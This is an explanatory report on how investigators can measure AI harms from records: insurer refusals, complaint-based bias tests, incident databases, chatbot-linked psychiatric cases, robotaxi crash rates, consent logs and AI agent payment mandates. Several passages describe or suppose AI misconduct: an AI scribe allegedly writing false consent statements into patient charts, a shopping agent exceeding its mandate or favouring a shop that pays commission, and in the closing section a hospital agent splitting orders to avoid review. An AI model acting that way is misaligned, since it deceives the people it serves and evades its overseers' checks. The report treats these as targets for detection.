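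An analyst might narrow the range by assuming that patients appeal wrongful refusals at least as often as correct ones. The error rate among all refusals could then be no higher than the reversal rate among appeals. That would lower Cigna's upper limit from 99 to 80 per cent, but the range would still be too wide to help much. The assumption may also be wrong, because patients consider the money at stake as well as the strength of their case. Former Cigna employees said that the tests on its list typically cost a few hundred dollars and that many patients would pay rather than appeal.

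Reviewing a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed gives a much better estimate of the overall error rate. If independent doctors re-read 400 of them and found 10 per cent wrong, Cigna's 5 per cent appeal rate and 80 per cent reversal rate would imply an overall error rate of 13.5 per cent (0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 10), give or take about 3 points. Michigan's figures for MiDAS are also informative because the agency reviewed its fraud findings whether or not the accused had complained.

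### When software chooses which cases people review

Insurers respond to most of this evidence by saying that people make the decisions to refuse. UnitedHealth's chief financial officer said in July 2026 that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care, and Cigna and Aetna have taken similar positions, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* quotes a Cohere Health statement that its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". Cigna says it created its list to speed up payment for routine screenings.

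Stacie Sutter, who works for a company that handles billing for hospitals and doctors, told TechTarget that the insurers' statement is technically true. But the software approves some requests immediately and sends the rest to reviewers, so it determines which requests anyone can refuse. Her employer's customers are on the other side of these disputes, but arithmetic supports her point. Suppose the software sends reviewers 20 per cent of group A's requests and 50 per cent of group B's, and the reviewers refuse 40 per cent of the requests they receive. They will refuse 8 per cent of group A's requests and 20 per cent of group B's. The software produces the whole gap, even though a person signs every refusal and the reviewers treat both groups alike. Whether the gap is unfair depends on whether group B's requests were weaker.

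Review times can show whether human reviewers affect decisions. When a doctor at Cigna signs a refusal in 1.2 seconds, the software has effectively decided the case. If reviewers spend fifteen minutes on each file and often approve it, the refusals are largely theirs. Responsibility is harder to assign when a reviewer reads the file but knows that the software has already declined to approve it. Reviewers who nearly always refuse such requests may be deferring to the software, or the software may be good at finding weak requests.

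Sutter wants insurers to publish separate approval, refusal and reversal rates for the requests that the software sends to reviewers and for those that it doesn't. These rates would be useful, but comparing them would not isolate the software's effect, because the software is supposed to send reviewers the weaker requests. A fairer comparison uses requests close to the approval threshold. Suppose the software approves anything that scores 0.80 or more. Requests scoring 0.79 and 0.80 should be almost identical, except that only those at 0.79 go to a reviewer. If reviewers refuse a quarter of the requests at 0.79, then being sent to a reviewer lowers a borderline request's chance of approval by about 25 percentage points.

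That would attribute the refusals to the routing, but independent doctors would still have to re-read a sample to determine whether the refusals were wrong. The result would apply only to requests near the threshold, and an investigator would have to get the scores and the threshold from the insurer or its contractor.

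## Complaints, incident reports and accident records

An insurer's log lists refused claims, but not which patients then went without treatment. Those patients can report what happened, but most people who suffer harm never report it, some people report harm that did not occur, and some groups complain more readily than others. An investigator therefore has to know or assume something about who makes reports to learn about harm from them.

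### Testing complaints as they arrive

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a test for whether a system harms some groups more than others. A regulator who collects complaints about a lender would apply it as follows:

1. She lists the groups to monitor, such as every combination of age, sex and race, and finds each group's share of all applicants.
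2. She chooses a factor, β, by which a group may be overrepresented among the complaints before she takes notice.
3. Each time a complaint arrives, she updates a running score for every group.
4. She flags a group when its score crosses a threshold, which allows for the number of groups and for her checking after every complaint.

If women under 25 make up 4 per cent of applicants and β is 1.5, the test is whether they will account for more than 6 per cent of complaints in the long run. It requires no information about individual applicants who don't complain. If two groups are overrepresented by the same factor, the test will usually flag the larger one first.

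### From complaints to harm

A flag shows only that a group complains more than its size would suggest. To conclude that the group also suffers more harm, the regulator has to assume a limit on how readily its members complain. Dai and colleagues divide the number of complaints by the number of harmful events, once for the group and once for all users. If the group's ratio is at most b times the overall ratio, then for a flagged group:

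relative risk ≥ β / b

The relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the rate among all users. With a β of 1.75 and a b of 1.25, a flagged group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average user.

If the regulator assumes too low a value for b, she can accuse a lender that treats everyone alike. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, and 2,000 of them belong to group A.

| | A complains twice as readily | A suffers twice the harm but complains half as readily |
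|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused, group A | 100 of 2,000 | 200 of 2,000 |
| Wrongly refused, others | 400 of 8,000 | 400 of 8,000 |
| Share of them who complain, A and others | 20% and 10% | 5% and 10% |
| Complaints, A and others | 20 and 40 | 10 and 40 |
| A's share of complaints | 33% | 20% |
| Overrepresentation of A | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| True relative risk of A | 1.00 | 1.67 |

In the first case the lender wrongly refuses 5 per cent of both groups, but a test with a β of 1.5 will eventually flag group A. Collecting more complaints only makes this false alarm more certain. In the second case the lender does treat group A worse, but the test is unlikely to flag the group however long it runs. The regulator can't use the complaints alone to tell the two cases apart, because b depends on the harmed people who didn't complain. She could estimate b by asking a random sample of applicants whether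 they had a bad experience and, if so, whether they complained.

Inferring an actual rate of harm takes stronger assumptions. Let t be how often harmed members of the group complain and f how often unharmed members do, each as a multiple of the average complaint rate among all users. If t is larger than f, then for a flagged group:

rate of harm ≥ (β − f) / (t − f)

Dai and colleagues give an example in which β is 1.5, f is 1 and t is 2, so at least half the group has been harmed. But if harmed members complained ten times as often as the average user, which is plausible when harm is rare, the same flag would imply only that at least about 6 per cent of the group had been harmed. The formula is therefore of little use without outside evidence on who complains.

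### Trials on vaccine and mortgage data

Dai and colleagues tried the test on a known side effect of Covid-19 vaccines, which raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in young men. The American database VAERS collects voluntary reports from patients and compulsory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. The researchers replayed its 2021 reports of myocarditis after Covid-19 vaccination in the order they arrived, with 29 groups defined by age and sex. They set β to 2, assuming that no group made false reports at more than twice the average reporting rate.

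The fastest of three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 22 February, after 34 reports, but its statistical guarantee is only approximate for small samples. The other two versions, whose guarantees hold for any number of reports, flagged the same group in late March, after 61 and 69 reports. The faster of these two took longer to flag boys aged 12 to 17, partly because the youngest of them could not get the vaccine until May. It needed 241 reports for that group.

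These numbers are encouraging, but the researchers knew which side effect to look for. Monitoring a thousand possible side effects at once would require a higher threshold and roughly twice as many reports. The test also requires knowing what share of vaccinated people each group makes up. No count by age and sex together was available, so the researchers estimated these shares by multiplying each age band's share by each sex's share.

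No comparable collection of complaints exists for mortgages, so Dai and colleagues simulated one from 183,000 applications that three large American lenders refused in 2019. They divided the applicants into 115 groups by age, sex and race, and counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They then varied who complained. The table gives the average number of complaints before the first alarm, using the faster of the two versions with a full guarantee.

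| β | Mostly applicants with healthy finances complain | Everyone refused complains | Mostly applicants in financial trouble complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

The first group flagged had an average true relative risk of 1.65 to 1.98, depending on the combination. The version with only an approximate guarantee was much quicker but less reliable. In one combination, it flagged a group after an average of 271 complaints, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

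Even 519 complaints may take a long time to collect. If one refused applicant in a hundred complained, the lenders would have to refuse about 52,000 people first. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 to protect against uneven complaining multiplies the number of complaints needed by at least eleven.

The mortgage trial's measure of harm also depends on how many of a group's applicants were healthy to begin with, because it counts the healthy applicants whom the lender refused as a share of all the group's applicants. If 80 per cent of one group's applicants are healthy, compared with 50 per cent overall, that group's relative risk is 1.6 even if the lender refuses healthy applicants from every group at the same rate. After a flag, someone would therefore still have to compare people at equal risk.

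Dai and colleagues (2026) propose a broader scheme called *aggregated individual reporting*. People report their experiences with one named system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to a planned response. For instance, a hospital might find that its AI note-taker tends to make mistakes about medicines taken on a schedule, and then warn its doctors. The researchers knew of no public scheme of this type in mainstream use for AI.

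### Databases of AI incidents

Existing public databases mostly collect news reports. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and combines press reports about the same event into one entry. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that the number of incidents in the database rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 surpassed the total for 2024.

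Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, attributes part of the rise to greater media attention. Journalists cover only some incidents, and people submit only some of that coverage. AI use also grew over the same period, so incidents could have risen even if each use had become safer. Nobody can correct for this, because the database covers every type of AI and no single measure of use would fit them all.

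The entries also vary too much in size and type for a count of them to measure harm. Dai and colleagues cite one about the decision by police in New Orleans to use banned facial recognition software, while another might describe a single wrong answer or a fault that affects millions of people. Attribution is often impossible too, because the AI developer is unknown in more than a third of the incidents since 2023. Atherton told Booth that reports of a scam on Facebook tend to mention Meta, which owns Facebook, but not the tool that produced the scam.

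To make the entries easier to compare, Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech and his colleagues use a language model to sort them by type of harm and severity. By this classification, reports of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of discrimination fell in 2025. The method has not been fully validated, and fewer reports of discrimination do not necessarily mean there was less discrimination. Discrimination is harder for a journalist to discover than a fake video, because a rejected applicant rarely knows how the software treated anyone else.

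Legal duties to report could reduce the dependence on news. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, require developers to report certain incidents to the authorities. But Booth notes that only the most serious or safety-critical incidents meet the reporting threshold. A developer could therefore comply fully without reporting thousands of small complaints that together reveal a pattern.

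### Chatbots in psychiatric records

Psychiatric records can reveal harm that patients might never report to a database. A Danish team led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of 53,974 people who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings in more than 10 million notes, and found them in 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read those notes separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

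The notes on 38 patients were judged compatible with harm from chatbot use. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in potentially helpful ways, such as for company or to understand their illness.

The 38 cases do not give a rate of harm, which would require counting the patients who used chatbots and checking all of them for harm. Dividing 38 by all 53,974 patients gives 0.07 per cent, but that total includes patients who never used a chatbot, and the 38 cases exclude any harm that staff didn't write down. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Dividing by the 126 patients whose notes mentioned chatbots gives 30 per cent, but staff probably mention a chatbot more often when it seems to be part of the problem.

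The study also can't show that chatbots made anyone worse, because a person may turn to a chatbot because they are already becoming delusional. The number of relevant notes rose over time, but in Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says that part of the increase probably reflects greater awareness among staff. He also thinks the study found only a small fraction of the cases. That is plausible, but the records can't show how many cases are missing.

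The cautions can disappear when a news-based database records such a study. The OECD runs a monitor that collects AI-related headlines from around the world. Its entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (OECD, 2026) treats the Danish study itself as an incident, on the grounds that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". The Danish researchers had written that their notes were not evidence of a causal effect. A count of the monitor's entries would therefore include 38 uncertain cases as one established harm.

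A larger American study has the same problem with its denominator. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Among those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, they found 28 whose psychosis a chatbot appeared to have worsened, or 0.013 per cent of all the patients. The 11 Danish patients with delusions make up a similar share, 0.020 per cent. The shares may be similar only because staff in both places mention chatbots about equally rarely.

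Bergson and colleagues say their estimate converges with OpenAI's figures, which show possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of weekly users and 0.01 per cent of messages. But those figures include signs of illness among all users or messages, whether or not the chatbot contributed. The American study covers more than three years and includes only patients whom staff connected with a chatbot, so a similar percentage means little.

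Twenty-four of the 28 American cases date from after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. If the cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have fallen after the release. A harmful model could explain the excess, but so could wider use and more alert staff. Dai and colleagues report that forum posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support also increased substantially after the release, so more people may have been at risk, whatever the model's effect on each of them.

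In *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users*, Morrin plans to measure how often patients' notes mention chatbots and which patients use them. Bergson and colleagues recommend that psychiatric staff routinely ask about AI use. This would supply the missing denominator, the number of patients who use AI. Chat logs could show whether a patient's delusion began before or after the conversation with the chatbot.

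### Crashes per mile

Driverless cars are much easier to assess, because investigators can divide crashes by miles driven and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, publishes such a comparison. It covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026, in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas.

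| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone suffered a serious injury or died | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Someone reported any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo has an interest in these results, but it has made them possible to check. It counts crashes from the reports that American operators must file with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, and lists which reports it used. The mileage data comes from Waymo alone. The result for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

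The human figures need more adjustment than Waymo's. Drivers don't report roughly a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for crashes with any injury. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74 per cent lower than the human rate. When calculating the human rate, Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others.

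Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined the federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They first merged 1,692 records into 977 incidents, because companies often file several reports on one crash. They then removed incidents that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or involved a car under manual control. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or "maybe" for only 22 per cent.

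Sixty-four of these crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, which had travelled about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. The researchers' judgements of which crashes were reportable are subjective, and companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the descriptions. But the federal data support those judgements. The police appear in the federal records of 68 per cent of the crashes judged reportable and 16 per cent of the others.

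The two sources differ most on San Francisco, where Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes. Most of the difference comes from the baseline, which is the rate of injury crashes among human drivers. The table compares the two sources' baselines without Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo, without the adjustment |
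|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 4.56 |

The baseline rates nearly match in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is 3.6 times as high in San Francisco. A likely reason is that Teoh and colleagues average over a wider urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets that its cars use. Waymo's choice seems fairer, since people would be driving on those streets if its cars weren't. Even with the lower baseline and the usual adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be about 64 per cent, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on which baseline is used.

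Empty cars also affect the injury figures. Nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to injure. The study provides little evidence about deaths. It found no fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, but human drivers would have had only about one in 50 million miles.

Insurance claims provide another check, because injured people and other drivers can file them without relying on Waymo's account of the crash. Teoh and colleagues say their results agree with a 2024 study based on claims. They add that claims data are not widely available and may cover only certain places and periods.

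All of these comparisons require mileage. American operators must report crashes but not miles, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that Waymo's competitors don't volunteer theirs. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes serious enough to report to the police that involved driverless cars from Cruise, which has since stopped operating them. Without Cruise's mileage, outsiders can't tell whether 41 was a lot.

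Raw counts can mislead. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes (94 per cent) that California recorded between the start of 2026 and 19 November, but Waymo may also have driven most of the miles. Comparisons over time can mislead too. In June 2025 NHTSA raised its threshold for reporting property damage to roughly the level at which drivers must tell the police, so the number of reports could have fallen without any change in the driving.

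### Dangerous driving without a crash

Crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash, such as delaying an ambulance, which may do serious harm. In an opinion article, *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, the climate campaigner Hatlestad (2026) notes that Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after they illegally passed stopped school buses. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) reports that NHTSA identified a pattern of driverless vehicles obstructing police and other emergency workers.

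The published rates also exclude freeways. In November 2026 California banned Waymo from freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones. The 82 per cent reduction applies only to ordinary streets, so the ban doesn't contradict it, and Waymo can't use it to show that its cars are safe on freeways.

Robotaxis drive some miles empty, so their crash rate is higher per mile with a passenger than per mile driven. Hatlestad reports that nearly half of the 121 million miles Waymo drove in California over 18 months had no passenger. If the same were true everywhere, Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become about 1.3 per million miles with a passenger. This is still far below the human rate of 3.77, but Waymo's advantage is smaller by this measure.

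The natural denominator for a rate of school bus violations is the number of times a car meets a stopped bus. Cameras on the buses could record both the cars that stop and the cars that drive past, for Waymo and for human drivers. A school district with such recordings could calculate a violation rate without any data from Waymo.

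## Consent and authorisation logs

Investigators need a record of consent to judge some actions, such as recording a medical appointment or spending someone's money, which may be harmless if the person agreed and harmful if they didn't. They don't need one for actions that are wrong regardless of consent, such as driving past a stopped school bus. A *consent log* stores a statement that a person agreed to something, along with the time and scope of the agreement. If the permission lets an AI agent act for the person, for instance by spending up to a limit, the record is a *mandate*.

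### What a stored yes can prove

An entry in a website's consent log might read "user 4471, 3 March, 14:02, notice version 7, advertising yes, analytics no". It identifies the person or device, the time, the wording on display and the uses allowed. The entry proves that the website's software stored a yes for advertising, but not that user 4471 read the notice or even pressed the button. A child who borrowed the phone, a box ticked in advance or a programming error could produce the same entry.

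The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts the burden of proving consent on the organisation that relies on it, not on the person who complains. *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either* (Kancherla, Santos and colleagues, 2024) lists seven requirements for valid consent to online tracking: it must be obtained before any data collection, freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous, readable and accessible, and revocable. A log records the time and scope of consent, so it can help show that consent came first and was specific. It is much weaker evidence that the person had a free choice or understood the notice.

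### Consent that stays on file after withdrawal

Kancherla and colleagues tested whether websites act on a visitor's withdrawal of consent. Between March and June 2024, they used a browser inside the EU to visit websites, accept tracking and then withdraw consent. At each stage they saved the cookies, the stored consent and the messages the site sent to other companies. Many sites in Europe store the visitor's choice as a standard text string that lists the companies and purposes the visitor has allowed.

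| Problem | Websites affected |
|---|---|
| The standard string still showed consent after withdrawal | 22 of 136 |
| Advertising or analytics cookies remained active after withdrawal | 69 of 120 |
| Visitors had to withdraw by a different route, such as email or browser settings | 32 of 158 |
| Visitors needed two or more steps to find the option to withdraw, but none to accept | 33 of 158 |

The 22 sites in the first row are the clearest cases of a false log, because the researchers had withdrawn consent themselves and knew that the stored record of consent was wrong. On 101 sites, companies that had received the original consent did not appear to receive the withdrawal. Some of these may be false alarms, since a site could have told the companies through its own servers, where the researchers couldn't see it. The cookie result is also less certain, because it relies on a tool that can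 mistake a necessary cookie for an advertising one, and because a leftover cookie doesn't prove that anyone used it.

An auditor who samples a consent log at random could easily miss a failure to record withdrawals. Suppose 100,000 visitors accept tracking and 2,000 later withdraw, but the site still lists all 100,000 as consenting. The log is 98 per cent correct, so an auditor who contacted 50 randomly chosen visitors would have a 36 per cent chance of reaching nobody who had withdrawn. She would do better to withdraw consent herself and check what the site stores.

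An investigator can also detect a faulty consent record without knowing what the visitor chose, by comparing copies of the record. Websites that use the consent software OneTrust store the visitor's choice in two places in the browser, one of which is a cookie. Where the two disagreed, Kancherla and colleagues found that the cookie was correct.

### A patient who read his own notes

Jose Saucedo, a patient in San Diego, says he found a false consent entry in his medical notes after an appointment at a Sharp HealthCare clinic in July 2025. In April of that year, Sharp had started using Abridge, an AI scribe that records conversations between doctors and patients and drafts the medical notes. De Marco's *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* reports that Saucedo's complaint alleges nobody told patients about the recording or gave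 them a chance to refuse, and that Abridge automatically added statements to their charts that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented". California law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it.

Saucedo learned of the recording only when he read the note. Patients can't easily check most of what a medical note contains, such as a diagnosis, but he could check the statement about consent because it described a conversation he had taken part in. Another doctor or an auditor reading the chart would have had no reason to doubt it. An auditor could have noticed a missing consent entry, but a false one makes the file look complete.

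According to the complaint, the clinic apologised, acknowledged the recording and told Saucedo that the audio could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month before deletion. Even if that account is accurate, the clinic admitted only to recording him, not to adding a false statement. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* reports that he filed the proposed class action in a state court in late November 2025. He wants damages, a correction to his records and an order that Sharp use the technology only with proper consent. Sharp declined to comment on the litigation. In December 2025, the case was pending and the false entries were still only alleged.

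The complaint estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, but one patient's note can't show how many of them had agreed. An investigator with access to the clinics' records could learn more by looking for visits without a recording. If 2 per cent of patients normally refuse, the chance that 500 in a row all agree is about 1 in 24,000, so a clinic that recorded 500 consecutive visits probably wasn't asking. Finding the same consent statement in every AI-drafted note would prove little, because an honest clinic would use the app only with patients who agreed, and its notes would all record consent too. For a single visit, the audio could show whether the doctor asked, unless the question came before the recording began. But if the vendor deletes audio after a month, a patient who reads the note later can dispute it only from memory.

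In April 2026, patients filed a proposed class action in federal court against two other Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, over the same software. They allege that they received no clear notice of the recording and gave no meaningful consent, Hughes reports in *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*. Her report does not mention false consent entries, the allegation that distinguishes the case against Sharp.

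### One purchase by an AI agent

When an AI agent makes a purchase, several companies record what it does, so an investigator can compare their records. The payment industry is still deciding what those records should contain. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) identifies four major standards that emerged within a year, each for a different layer of the payment process. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Google contributed one of them, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins, in April 2026.

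Suppose a customer asks an AI assistant for the best deal on running shoes in size 42, for at most $120. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* imagines a similar request, after which the customer receives shoes they would never have chosen and disputes the charge. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the records that such a purchase should produce if the customer isn't there to approve the final choice:

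1. The customer gives the instruction, and the assistant turns it into terms such as a size and a price limit. AP2 doesn't specify how.
2. The assistant writes the terms into two *open* mandates, one for what it may buy and one for how it may pay. A screen that runs on ordinary code, not a language model, shows them to the customer, who signs them digitally.
3. The assistant chooses a pair of shoes, and the shop sends back a signed description of the cart. The assistant then signs a *closed* checkout mandate for that cart. It contains the cart's hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. The shop checks the cart against the customer's terms.
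4. The assistant signs a closed payment mandate with the same hash. The company that holds the customer's payment details checks it against the payment terms and releases a credential for the purchase. The shop's payment processor checks that the credential fits this cart.
5. The shop and the processor issue receipts that show whether they accepted the mandates.
6. If the customer disputes the charge, an investigator recalculates the hashes and checks that the mandates and receipts belong together.

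Different mismatches between these records point to different harms.

| Records compared | Example of a mismatch | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and open mandate | The customer said $120, but the mandate allows $210 | The assistant misunderstood or changed the instruction |
| Open mandate and cart | The limit is $120, but the cart costs $150 | The assistant exceeded its authority and the shop didn't stop it |
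| Cart and payment | The cart costs $110, but the charge is $130 | The shop or its processor overcharged |
| Cart and delivery | The cart contains size 42, but size 40 arrives | The shop sent the wrong goods |
| Open mandate and all purchases under it | Two shops each sold the customer a pair | The assistant bought twice |

AP2 handles the second and third comparisons well, because ordinary code has to make them before any money moves. The first depends on the customer's original words, which AP2 doesn't require anyone to keep. For the last, AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the first shop has rejected it, but a shop that sees only its own sale can't tell whether the agent has followed this rule.

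Longer-lasting permissions make this last problem worse. If a customer allows an agent to spend $200 a month and it spends $90 at each of three shops, each purchase is within the limit but the $270 total exceeds it. EMVCo (2026), which manages the technical specifications for card payments, published a draft framework on 1 September that addresses cumulative budgets and recurring purchases. It proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer where the companies involved could register what the customer authorised and look it up before, during and after a payment. EMVCo accepted comments until 30 September and has not yet turned the draft into a specification.

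### What a signed mandate leaves open

Mastercard has developed a companion standard, Verifiable Intent, with Google. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes it as consistent, verifiable evidence of what the user approved. The digital signature is strong evidence that someone with the customer's key signed those terms and that nobody has changed them since. But people sign terms without reading them, just as they click through consent banners. AP2 also accepts open mandates signed by a trusted provider of AI agents instead of the customer. In that case, the evidence that the customer agreed comes from the company whose agent's actions are in dispute.

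The terms may leave out what mattered most to the customer, even if the customer read all of them. A shop's software can check that shoes cost less than $120, but not that they were the "best deal". American Express published its own framework in October 2026, in which the customer approves the instructions and the agent receives a payment credential tied to them. The framework had no live integrations at the time. The company has promised that it will protect eligible customers against charges caused by an agent's error. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports the company's warning that claims may fail if the instruction used subjective terms such as "best" or "really nice".

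An agent can also follow every term and still serve someone else. Suppose it buys the shoes for $118 from a shop that pays the agent's provider a commission, while another shop sells the same pair for $95. All the records would still match. Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* notes that standards can codify identity and consent, but that an agent's loyalty to its user is a separate matter. An investigator could look for disloyalty across many purchases by comparing what the customer paid with the cheapest offer that met each mandate at the time, then checking whether the difference was larger at shops that paid commission. She would need the offers that the agent passed over, but AP2's mandates and receipts cover only the cart it chose.

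Another proposal records more of the agent's choices. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out that a customer who asks for a holiday under $3,000 has approved a budget, not every decision within it. The protocol stores the terms a merchant offered and the agent accepted, and it pauses expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. An investigator could use these records to distinguish at least some of the customer's own decisions from the agent's.

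### The banks' call for an audit trail

Under AP2, the shop and the agent can supply the checkout mandate in a dispute, while the payment companies can supply only the payment mandate. The standard doesn't specify how long anyone must keep either mandate or how a bank could obtain the checkout mandate. A bank may therefore see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports this problem from a banking conference in November.

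On 22 September 2026, six banks (NatWest, ING, Capital One, Bank of America, ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia) called for an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do, what authority the customer granted, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). Recording the customer's request would preserve the instruction that AP2 leaves out, so an investigator could check whether the agent had translated it correctly.

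The call is part of a set of five voluntary principles with no timetable. InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026) describes them in most detail. The banks also propose that each company should receive only the data it needs. These two aims conflict to some extent, because a customer's conversation with an assistant may reveal an illness or a pregnancy as well as a shopping list. The banks also have their own interest in a complete trail, because they want liability to reflect where an error entered the process, and the trail would help a bank show that the error was someone else's. The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* reports that the banks plan a further paper on how to apply the principles.

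### When an unwanted payment counts as authorised

In the United States, a customer can prove that an agent ignored its instructions and still have no claim against the bank. A legal summary on Mondaq explains how the rules differ by type of payment:

- For electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account, Regulation E presumes that a payment is authorised if the customer gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent went beyond what the customer intended.
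- For credit cards, Regulation Z treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. This arguably covers an agent that exceeded its limits. But the customer can still dispute goods that they didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed, and in practice the shop bears the loss.
- For wire transfers and commercial payments, state law generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith, even if nobody authorised the payment.

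The bank's position changes if the customer had told it the agent no longer had permission, or if the bank broke its own security procedures. Some banks are allocating risk the same way in their contracts. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, Wells Fargo's terms have treated every transaction by a customer's AI agent as authorised since 24 November 2026. JPMorgan Chase's terms will do the same from January 2027 for customers who give an agent access, although the bank says it doesn't let outside agents log in.

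These rules affect what an investigator can learn from bank records. A regulator who measured agents' mistakes by counting unauthorised transfers would miss those that the law classes as authorised. Credit card disputes could also mislead her, because a customer who dislikes the agent's choice has a reason to describe it as a failed delivery. A rise in such disputes might therefore reflect bad agents rather than bad shops. She may also be unable to tell which payments came from agents, since the bank's records don't distinguish an agent that logs in with the customer's password from the customer.

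The customer may still have a claim against the company that provides the agent. No American statute settles these disputes, so courts will have to consider what the customer said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The summary on Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs, collect the bags and check them in again. The ticket would match the mandate, but the customer's case would rest on a condition that nobody wrote down because any human travel agent would have assumed it.

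### Watching budgets and public filings

An institution can also give an AI agent a remit, such as ordering supplies or allocating staff, and the agent may gradually exceed it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for this with open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. It draws on 14 interviews with specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety, and lists 12 types of trace that outsiders might observe. One type is procurement records, budget allocations and regulatory filings that show an institution drifting from its intended course. The paper rates these records as highly feasible to monitor but of only medium value for detection. Its top priorities are conversations that users publish, unexpected connections between computer systems, and differences between what an AI system tells its operators and what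 it does.

Suppose a public hospital lets an agent reorder gloves and dressings without approval, up to $10,000 an order. An investigator can use that mandate as a baseline. If the hospital's published payments show orders just under $10,000 rising from five a month to sixty, some for software, the agent may be splitting large purchases to avoid review. But staff also split orders to stay below a limit, and managers may have widened the agent's mandate without publishing the change. The payments would show the hospital and its suppliers, but probably not whether a person or a program placed each order. To attribute the orders to the agent, the investigator would need the hospital's internal logs.

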